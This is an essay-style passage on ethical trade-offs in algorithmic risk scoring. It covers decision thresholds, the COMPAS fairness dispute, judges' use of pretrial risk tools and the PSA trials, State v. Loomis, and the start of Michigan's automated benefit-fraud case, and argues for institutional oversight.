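# Ethical Trade-offs in AI Across Contexts, and the Case for Human Oversight Boards and External Watchdogs

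## Why the same AI system raises different ethical questions in different settings

Governments, insurers, employers and banks use AI systems to make or support decisions about individual people. Most of these systems take in data about a person and produce a score for how likely it is that, for example, a defendant will be rearrested, a claimant is committing fraud, or a patient is well enough to go home. Somebody then acts on the score, or programs a computer to act on it automatically. Some of the scores will be wrong. A false positive occurs when the system flags someone who does not have the property it is looking for, such as an honest claimant marked as a likely fraudster. A false negative occurs when it fails to flag someone who does, such as a real fraudster.

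Whether an organisation should use an AI system depends on the deployment context as well as on the system's accuracy and bias. The deployment context covers whom the organisation uses the system to judge, how the output affects them, and what redress they have when the output is wrong.

The philosopher Robert Long has a neat illustration. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, starts from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of rearrest. Judges consult the score when they decide whether to hold someone in jail before trial. Now suppose that another authority uses the same score to hand out cash to people at high risk of rearrest. The software is identical and so are its mistakes. But a false positive in the first setting is a person in jail who would have stayed out of trouble, and in the second it is a person with some money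 that the scheme meant for somebody else. (Long uses the pair for an argument about measures of fairness, which conflict with one another whenever groups differ in their base rate, the share of the group that has the property in question.)

Smaller features of the setting matter too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes interaction design, such as how a screen presents the score and how long the official has to decide, from intervention design, which includes the actions the official can then take. Simple decision theory shows how much depends on those actions.

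### A rule for when to act

Let p be the probability that a person really has the property, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back carries an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the score above which an output should lead to action. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit Pauker and Kassirer with first deriving it, in 1975, for doctors who must choose a treatment without knowing whether the patient is ill. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the usual source in machine learning. Its rule is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost,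 even if another prediction is more probable. For example, a bank can be right to block a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The costs don't have to be money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. It rises as false positives get worse and falls as false negatives do.

A welfare agency's model might estimate a 0.7 probability that a claimant has committed fraud. The agency could send a letter asking for documents or stop the benefit. The losses below are invented and use a common scale.

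| Action | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Threshold | Expected cost of acting at 0.7 | Expected cost of not acting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for documents | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Stopping the benefit | 20 | 4 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 2.8 |

The agency should send the letter but not stop the benefit. If the model's probabilities are right, about seventy of every hundred claimants with this score are committing fraud and thirty are not. Sending letters would annoy those thirty honest people, while stopping benefits would take away their households' income, even though the model performs equally well in both cases.

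The main ethical judgment in this example is the agency's choice of 20 to represent how bad a wrongful stop is. Had it chosen 9, the threshold would have been 0.69, and the same score would have justified stopping the money. The agency cannot determine which figure is correct from data on past fraud. Long calls thresholds value-laden because whoever sets one has taken a position on how bad each mistake is, whether or not they wrote it down.

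One can also use the rule in reverse, to infer from a threshold how much worse one error is judged to be than the other. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline that recommends considering preventive medication when a woman's predicted risk of invasive breast cancer within five years exceeds 0.0166. Under the rule, this threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 59 times worse than needless medication. In criminal law, the greater concern is punishing the innocent. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times worse than a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a 0.91 probability of guilt. Both positions seem defensible, and a single standard of "accurate enough" would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

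Recent work applies the same reasoning beyond courts and clinics. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines whether to keep each donor kidney in the normal order of allocation or route it out of sequence. It tries seven weightings of the two possible errors, which move the threshold between 0.91 and 0.10, and uses 2/3 for its main results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines the release of AI models after red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay needs at least 915 tests without a failure if the harm rate is one in a hundred. At a harm rate of one in ten thousand, the regulator needs 92,097, which the paper considers out of reach of existing practice.

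### Whose costs, and which probability

The rule is only as good as the numbers that go into it, and there are several ways to get them wrong.

Costs vary from person to person. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4 percent, but a $50 payment only above 23 percent. The same applies to claimants. If a wrongful stop costs 20 for someone with savings and 100 for someone with none, the second person's threshold is 0.96. Organisations still commonly set one threshold for everybody, a practice that Dominitz and Manski criticise in medical guidelines. *Algorithmic decision making and the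 cost of fairness* (2017), which works out the rule for bail, also gives every detention the same cost and leaves out long-term effects. The paper acknowledges both simplifications, but a court that adopted its threshold would be adopting them too.

The ethical questions also depend on who bears the losses from a wrong decision. Elkan discusses a well-known set of German credit data whose publishers assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 5 to lending to a bad one. A bank using those figures would refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of default. Elkan objects to the accounting, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should carry the same cost. A simpler, ethical objection is that the cost of 1 represents the bank's forgone profit and omits any loss to the applicant who needed the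 loan.

The probability can also be misleading. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70 percent of the people scored at 0.7 have the property. Many models' scores only rank people from less to more suspicious, so comparing them with 0.83 is meaningless.

Even a calibrated model can lose its calibration when it moves. Elkan proves a formula for how a predicted probability should change when the base rate does. Suppose that developers trained the fraud model on a file in which half the cases were fraudulent, and that an agency then uses it on claimants of whom one in twenty is committing fraud. The claimant who scored 0.7 now has a true probability of about 0.11, too low even for the letter. Nobody has touched the code. (The calculation assumes that fraudulent and honest claimants look the same to the model in both places,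 which is optimistic.)

Finally, an agency has limited staff. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) observes that thresholds derived from a model's predictive performance and a fixed cost ratio don't adjust when operating conditions such as capacity change. If a threshold of 0.2 generates ten thousand letters and the agency can read only two thousand replies, some honest claimants will wait months for an answer. The cost of a false positive was set at 1 on the assumption that someone would read the reply, so it doesn't account for this delay.

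### The objection that rights are not costs

Some readers will object to weighing the harm of taking away an innocent person's income against the benefits. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are side-constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of good results and are not one more factor to be weighed. Pomona College's lecture notes *Nozick on Rights* illustrate the idea with a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people only by executing one innocent man. If the man's right is a constraint, the sheriff may not execute him, regardless of how many lives it would save.

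The threshold rule has a milder version of the sheriff's problem. Suppose a hundred claimants each score 0.9. Stopping all their benefits has an expected cost of 200 (ten honest people at 20 each), while leaving them alone has an expected cost of 360. Under the rule, the agency should stop all hundred. Ten honest households then lose their income so that the agency can catch ninety other people, and the lower expected cost is a poor justification to offer any of the ten. Adding a large penalty for each violated right does not resolve the objection, because the agency would still be trading one person's right against other people's gains. Long notes that many would reject this "utilitarianism of rights" as the wrong way to think about rights.

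The objection runs into difficulty because the agency, unlike the sheriff who knows his man is innocent, does not know which ten of its hundred claimants are innocent. If no gain could justify a risk of wronging an innocent person, then C_FP is infinite and the threshold is 1, so no agency could stop a payment and no court could convict anybody. Long accepts that needless detention involves rights as well as welfare, and leaves open how a decision under risk should combine them. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) finds it defensible in principle to treat fairness constraints on algorithms as ends in themselves (the deontological view) or as means to better outcomes (the consequentialist view), provided that their advocates acknowledge the constraints' downsides. European practice mixes the two views. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) links the EU's fundamental rights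 to the deontological view and cost-benefit analysis to the consequentialist one.

The objection is most workable when it applies to the list of permitted actions. Luis Frota, who works on social protection at the International Labour Office, takes roughly this position in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026). Frota argues that prediction inherently involves error, so predictive techniques may inform a decision about someone's entitlement but must not constitute the decision. An agency could then use a score of 0.7, or even 0.95, to choose whose file to open first, but it would still have to give the claimant evidence about her own case before stopping any benefits. On this view, the threshold rule remains a sensible way to choose among permissible actions, but another argument has to establish which actions are permissible.

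### Decisions that shut people out

Stopping a benefit is an exclusionary decision, meaning one that denies or withdraws something a person needs, such as income, care, work or liberty. The letter may lead to an exclusionary decision but is not one itself.

An AI system can contribute to excluding someone by producing a negative output, such as a high fraud score or a low credit score, or by producing no usable output because it lacks data about the person. In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (2025), the MIT economist Catherine Tucker calls the second problem algorithmic exclusion. She compares it to a car's navigation system in a tunnel, where even an excellent map is useless to the driver without the car's position. A credit model that needs five years of formal income history cannot score a worker who has lived on informal or gig jobs. Statisticians can often estimate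 missing data, but Tucker's research suggests that many commercial systems, including some at companies connected to credit bureaus, return no prediction.

Such gaps are more common among people with low incomes. Poorer and older Americans are less likely to have broadband or a smartphone, and American credit scores have traditionally counted mortgage payments but not rent. The threshold rule cannot be applied to a person with such a gap, because there is no p to compare with the threshold. The outcome then depends on the default, which for a lender is usually to refuse the loan. An auditor who checks the system's outputs for bias will also miss these people, because the system produced no output for them.

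Tucker's evidence is mostly illustrations, and she does not recommend what an organisation should do when it finds such a gap. She also concedes that being invisible can protect people. A fuller record would not benefit someone an immigration agency is trying to find, so she limits her proposal to systems whose predictions would leave the person better off.

Some exclusions are much more dangerous than others. Six criteria account for most of the difference, and the two actions in the fraud example differ widely on nearly all of them.

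| Criterion | Question | Letter asking for documents | Stopping the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much does the person lose? | An hour or two | Rent and food |
| Reversibility | Can a later correction undo the harm? | Almost entirely | Back pay does not undo an eviction |
| Alternatives | Can the person get the same thing elsewhere? | Hardly matters | There is usually no second welfare agency |
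| Ability to contest | Can the person find out why, and object in time? | Replying is the objection | Only by an appeal, with no income meanwhile |
| Visibility of errors | Will anyone learn that the decision was wrong? | Yes, when the documents arrive | Only if the person appeals or someone investigates |
| Number affected at once | How many people does one mistake reach? | Possibly thousands | Possibly thousands |

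The first three criteria belong in C_FP, and a careful agency could try to estimate them. Visibility is harder to deal with because it affects whether the agency ever learns that its estimates are wrong. A bank finds out when it lends to a bad customer, but it never sees the repayments that a good customer it refused would have made, so nothing in its own records prompts it to relax its lending standards.

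Relying on an Amnesty International investigation, Frota reports that Serbia's Social Card registry, launched in 2022, excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people from social assistance, with Roma and people with disabilities over-represented. The data were often out of date or misclassified. For example, the registry still listed cars that their owners had long since sold for scrap, and it recorded a donation towards a funeral as income. The reform that multiplied these errors also gave social workers, who were best placed to notice them, less discretion to visit people at home and check.

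### What the law singles out

Legislators have made their own judgments about which decisions matter most. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This test mainly concerns how severely a decision affects one individual, and it does not become stricter when the same error affects twenty thousand people. The word "solely" also gives organisations an obvious way to avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process.

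Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the areas in which a system can count as high-risk, including education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for public assistance. Frota gives three reasons for including them: the effect on people's livelihoods, their dependence on the authority, and the difficulty of contesting the result. These correspond closely to severity, alternatives and ability to contest. A list of areas is easier to apply than six criteria that require judgement, but it is less precise, because one area can include both trivial and ruinous steps.

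In the United States, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025, a Senate bill, combines the two methods. As Tucker quotes it, the bill defines a critical decision as one with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on access to, or the cost or terms of, things such as education, work, utilities, credit, healthcare or housing. The list does not include liberty, and public benefits could be covered only by a catch-all clause for other services and programmes. Tucker's main criticism is that the bill does not address people about whom the system returns nothing. She wants American legislators to name "exclusion" as a harm alongside bias and discrimination, and proposes a matching change to the EU's rules.

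### Forms of oversight, and the reasons for them

The usual remedy for a dangerous decision is to involve a person. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and can step in, but doesn't have to approve each decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives examples of both from clinical trials. A researcher confirms each participant the software selects, whereas the software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes the difficult ones to staff. The paper also describes a third arrangement, human in command, in which people keep ultimate authority over the system and its objectives.

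They propose matching the form of oversight to the level of risk. That seems right, but their choice of examples shows how easy it is to get the match wrong. They consider monitoring enough for financial fraud detection. This is plausible for card payments, where the bank can restore a blocked card the same day, but it would be reckless for a welfare agency that stops benefits when its system detects possible fraud.

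Reviewers depart from a system's recommendation (an override) less often than they should because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a recommendation without enough independent checking. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers catch errors, even where the law requires reviewers to be present. Frota warns that a caseworker may have a formal role in the decision but lack the authority, time, information or incentive to disagree. Kandikatla and Radeljić mention a further risk, the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the decision takes the blame for a failure that began in the software.

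Doubts like these led Ben Green, who researches governments' use of algorithms and whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, to call for a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight. In institutional oversight, an organisation reviews whether and how anyone may use a system, rather than reviewing individual outputs. An oversight board is a standing group that reviews an organisation's decisions and has advisory or binding powers. An external watchdog examines the organisation from outside, and may be a regulator, court, auditor, evaluator, newsroom or campaign group. Amnesty International played this part in Serbia. An audit is an independent examination of a system or organisation against a stated standard.

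Advocates of these arrangements give six main reasons for involving people:

- Catching errors: a person may notice that an output is wrong.
- Judging individual circumstances: a person can recognise that a donation for a funeral is not income.
- Contestability: someone who objects needs a person with the power to listen and change the decision.
- Legitimacy: some decisions should come only from a person or body with the authority to make them, however accurate the software.
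- Accountability: somebody must answer for the decision afterwards.
- Independence from the developer's interests: whoever profits from a system should not be the only judge of whether it is fit for use.

Each of these reasons can fail without the others failing. If reviewers added more errors than they removed, that would defeat the argument from catching errors but would not affect the argument from legitimacy. And even an excellent caseworker cannot provide independence while employed by the agency.

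## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

COMPAS, the tool in Long's example, is also the subject of the best-known dispute over whether an algorithm is fair. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed it. In Broward County, Florida, most people who enter the jail answer a COMPAS questionnaire. The software, which does not use race as an input, then produces separate scores for the risk of a new crime, of a violent crime and of missing a court date. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

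Pretrial detention jails people whom no court has convicted, and its errors are almost impossible to detect. A judge may learn from the newspaper that a released defendant was dangerous, but never finds out that a jailed defendant was harmless, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2014, US Attorney General Eric Holder asked the US Sentencing Commission to study whether risk scores were biased. The commission did not launch a study, so the newsroom ProPublica ran its own in 2016.

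ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, kept only the pretrial scores, and matched those defendants by name and date of birth with later criminal records. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for failing to appear in court. They treated any medium or high score as flagging a risk of recidivism, and compared the results for Black and white defendants.

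| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate of new arrests | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS risk scores were biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it had rated white defendants as lower risk far more often than Black defendants.

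Northpointe's researchers replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. They pointed to the share of flagged people who were arrested again, which was nearly the same in both groups. Statisticians call this predictive parity. COMPAS also roughly meets a closely related standard, calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of a new arrest whatever their race.

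ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they used different groups. ProPublica counted how many of the people with no new arrest had been flagged by COMPAS. That number matters to a harmless defendant who is worried about going to jail. Northpointe counted how many of the people COMPAS flagged had a new arrest, which matters more to a judge looking at a score of 8.

ProPublica made a mistake in building its data, but it affects the dispute less than one might expect. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the file contained too many recidivists, which raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake distorts the last two rows of the table but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those describes only people with the same outcome.

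### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a tool that satisfies Northpointe's measure will usually fail ProPublica's. Her argument uses four quantities, each calculated for one group of defendants:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag.
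- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flagged.

In a group of N defendants, pN have a new arrest, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. These are the true positives. Since a fraction PPV of all flags are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate:

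FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity holds however the predictions are made, so it applies to a judge's hunches as well as to a tool's scores. It means that if two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 3,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
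| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People with a new arrest | 1,500 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 975 | 390 |
| Wrongly flagged | 650 | 260 |
| People without a new arrest | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 11% |

The tool flags the same share of people who are later arrested in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable for both. But among people who are not later arrested, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

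Designers can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making something else unequal. To lower group A's false positive rate to 11 percent while keeping PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 84 percent of the group's future arrests. On the Broward data, Chouldechova calculates that matching the two false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70 percent. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. A court that used separate cut-offs would treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently, which many people would consider plainly discriminatory.

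*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off. The first of its three conditions is that the score is calibrated within each group. The other two are that the average score is the same in both groups among people who have the predicted outcome, and also among people who don't. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

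This follows from a few lines of algebra. Let y be the average score of people who have the property and x the average score of people who lack it. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. Rearranging gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his co-authors also show that meeting the conditions even approximately requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

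### How the use of a score changes the fairness question

Which measure a court should give up is an ethical choice that depends on what happens to the people with high scores. Neither result is enough to settle it.

Suppose each flagged defendant spends 30 extra days in jail. Chouldechova shows that, under a policy like this, the gap in average punishment between Black and white defendants who would not have reoffended equals the extra days multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. On the Broward figures, the Black defendants in this group would spend about 6.4 more days in jail, on average, than the white defendants. For this use, ProPublica's measure describes a serious harm and who suffers it.

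If the same flag instead brought an offer of support, such as drug treatment, help finding work or a lift to court, a false positive would do little harm, as with the cash payments in Long's example. The federal courts have a score called the PCRA that is meant to direct risk-reduction efforts of this kind. The more harmful error would be the false negative, and white defendants would be the ones at a disadvantage. In the Broward table, among those who were later arrested again, 48 percent of white defendants would have missed the offer, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

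However, if a defendant has to attend weekly check-ins and goes to jail for missing one, the "support" is partly a punishment, and false positives become harmful again.

### Objections to the error rates

All of these figures measure crime by arrests, which are a poor record of it. According to FBI statistics cited by Chouldechova, American police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some of ProPublica's false positives may therefore be people who reoffended without getting caught.

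A bigger problem arises if police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other. If 40 percent of people in each group reoffend, but police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in the first group and half in the second, the recorded reoffending rates are 30 and 20 percent. A score that matches those records passes the calibration test while rating the first group as one and a half times as risky as the second. This undermines Northpointe's defence at least as much as ProPublica's criticism, because both rely on the same arrest data.

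Other authors deny that unequal error rates measure unfairness. The criminologists Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp responded to ProPublica that calibration is the proper test, and Long rejects equality of false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to agree is that a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. If police began arresting another 1,500 harmless members of group A for trivial offences, and the tool gave them all low scores, the group's false positive rate would fall from 43 to 22 percent, even though the same 650 people would still be wrongly flagged and 1,500 more would have an arrest on their record.

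This seems a good argument against making equal false positive rates a target, but a weaker one for ignoring them, since they show who bears the burden of a policy. Differences in criminal history don't fully explain the Broward gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova finds that the odds of a flag were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and still 1.72 times higher after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. A court that found this burden unacceptable could reduce it by changing the consequences of a flag, without altering the score.

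### What judges do with the scores

In American courts a judge decides the case, so the effect of a risk score depends on whether the judge follows it. The arguments so far leave out this step, as if a high score decided the case.

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* compares decisions before and after the change, using records of more than a million criminal cases. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, The Intercept (2020) reports, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016 as judges returned to their old habits. The overall increase in pretrial release was small, and missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Before-and-after comparisons can pick up other changes that happened at the same time, but such changes are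 a less plausible explanation for an effect that appears suddenly and then fades.

The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, in which the predictions judges received stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed. The judges' decisions shifted with the recommendations. Part of a prediction's apparent influence therefore comes from whoever decided that a moderate score should carry the advice to release.

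Virginia used its risk assessment tool at sentencing to try to keep the lowest-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Kentucky and Virginia as case studies in a policy brief, and their longer paper on Virginia, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined how sentences changed after the tool was introduced. People with high scores received longer sentences, and people with low scores received shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that recidivism fell, and judges relied on the scores less over time.

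They trace part of the disappointing result to young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of a new offence and raises a score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. This leniency serves an aim that the score leaves out, so an evaluation that looks only at prediction would wrongly count it as a mistake. It is one of the clearer examples of why judges should consider individual circumstances.

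Other departures are harder to defend. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. So a defendant's freedom can depend on which judge hears the case. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) reports a federal judge's finding that local judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time. A federal appeals court agreed that the county's cash bail system violated due process.

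The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* blames the politics of how judges win and keep their jobs. That fits with the fact that voters hear about the released defendant who commits a crime but never about the jailed one who wouldn't have. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) studies judges' related concern that a score that misrepresents risk will damage their own legitimacy.

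### The randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Randomised trials give much stronger evidence than before-and-after comparisons. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to produce scores for missing court and for new crime, and a flag for violent crime. A local formula turns these into a recommendation for cash bail or for a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the PSA printout to the judicial officer at the first hearing only when the case number ended in an even digit.

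Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The court granted signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of 948 with it. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that the PSA led to milder decisions for women and harsher ones for men with high scores.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, then used the interim data to compare three arrangements: the human alone, the human with the PSA, and the PSA alone. Officers' decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30 percent of cases when they had not seen it and in about 25 percent when they had. Seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate. But having officers decide did prevent some errors. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse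 than either arrangement with a human, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results. The PSA shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 percent when it was not. But 28 percent of defendants in the PSA group had a new offence on record, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

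The researchers offer two likely explanations. The PSA was poor at separating risky from safe defendants in Dane County, and bail itself seems to have had little effect on how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail.

The second explanation shows that the threshold rule assumes acting on a true positive always prevents harm. If bail changes the behaviour of only one defendant in twenty, imposing it on a typical defendant is worthwhile only if the misconduct is at least twenty times as bad as the bail. Better predictions of who will offend cannot correct this assumption. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose that courts consider what would happen to each defendant under each available decision. They distinguish four groups: defendants whom bail would stop from offending, those who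 would not offend either way, those who would offend either way, and those whom bail would make worse.

Their data come from a second PSA trial, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files with no hearing. The Utah judges were much harsher than the tool. They set cash bail when it recommended release in 52.7 percent of cases without the PSA and in 46.1 percent with it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges who disagreed with the tool had mostly been more lenient. Requiring judges to follow the recommendation would therefore have increased cash bail in Wisconsin and reduced it in Utah. Whether Utah's decisions were better with the PSA depends on the values that the researchers enter, and the PSA looks better the more harm they attribute to cash bail.

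Generalising from these trials requires caution because in both, the same officials handled cases with and without the PSA, and what they learned from one kind of case may have influenced how they handled the other. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, and examined how a trial's design can affect its estimates.

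### State v. Loomis and the rules in 2026

The leading American decision on risk scores at sentencing also comes from Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

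Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. The score described groups of offenders, although he was entitled to an individualized sentence, and COMPAS took his gender into account.

In *State v. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court accepted the use of gender because including it makes the predictions more accurate. ProPublica's data give some support to that point. In Broward, 61.2 percent of men with high scores had a new arrest within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women, so interpreting a high score the same way for both would overstate women's risk of a new arrest.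 The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The Wisconsin court did set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned how the tool treats minority offenders.

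These safeguards are hard for a judge to apply. Even if she is warned that a score may be biased, she doesn't know how much to discount it, and she can't work that out when the formula is secret. If she also lists other reasons for a sentence, an appeal court can't easily tell whether the score influenced it. Being able to correct the inputs helps a defendant whose record contains somebody else's conviction, for example, but not one who thinks the formula gives too much weight to a correct answer.

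Risk scores are still widely used. Imai, Shin and colleagues report that, as of June 2026, dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the PSA for their first decisions on release. Statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia permit risk scores at sentencing if the sentence stays within the accepted guidelines.

Some states have gone further than Wisconsin in letting defendants contest risk scores. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and documents behind pretrial tools to public inspection and prevents developers from claiming trade secrecy. Illinois, which ended cash bail in 2023, prohibits detaining someone solely because of a score. It also gives defence lawyers the scoring system and the right to challenge its validity. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools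 that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity.

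## Fraud accusations against benefit claimants in Michigan and the Netherlands

Unlike defendants with high risk scores, most people whom the state of Michigan accused of unemployment benefit fraud between October 2013 and August 2015 had no chance of a hearing before a judge. A computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) compared their records, determined that they had committed fraud and billed them. In the Netherlands, over much the same period, civil servants reviewed the files of parents whom a risk model had flagged for possible errors in their childcare benefits. Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations there too, which suggests that human decision-makers may not have protected the Michigan claimants.

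### How MiDAS turned mismatched records into fraud

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a thirty-year-old system with MiDAS, which cost $47 million. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of the fraud investigation unit.

MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the earnings that claimants reported each week and the wages that employers reported each quarter. To compare the two, it spread the quarterly wages evenly over every week of the quarter. In a hypothetical case, a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks, truthfully reporting no earnings. MiDAS would credit her with $600 in every week and so find seven weeks of undeclared wages. The agency had also made mistakes when it moved its old records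 into MiDAS, and the system left out recent documents that claimants had sent on paper.

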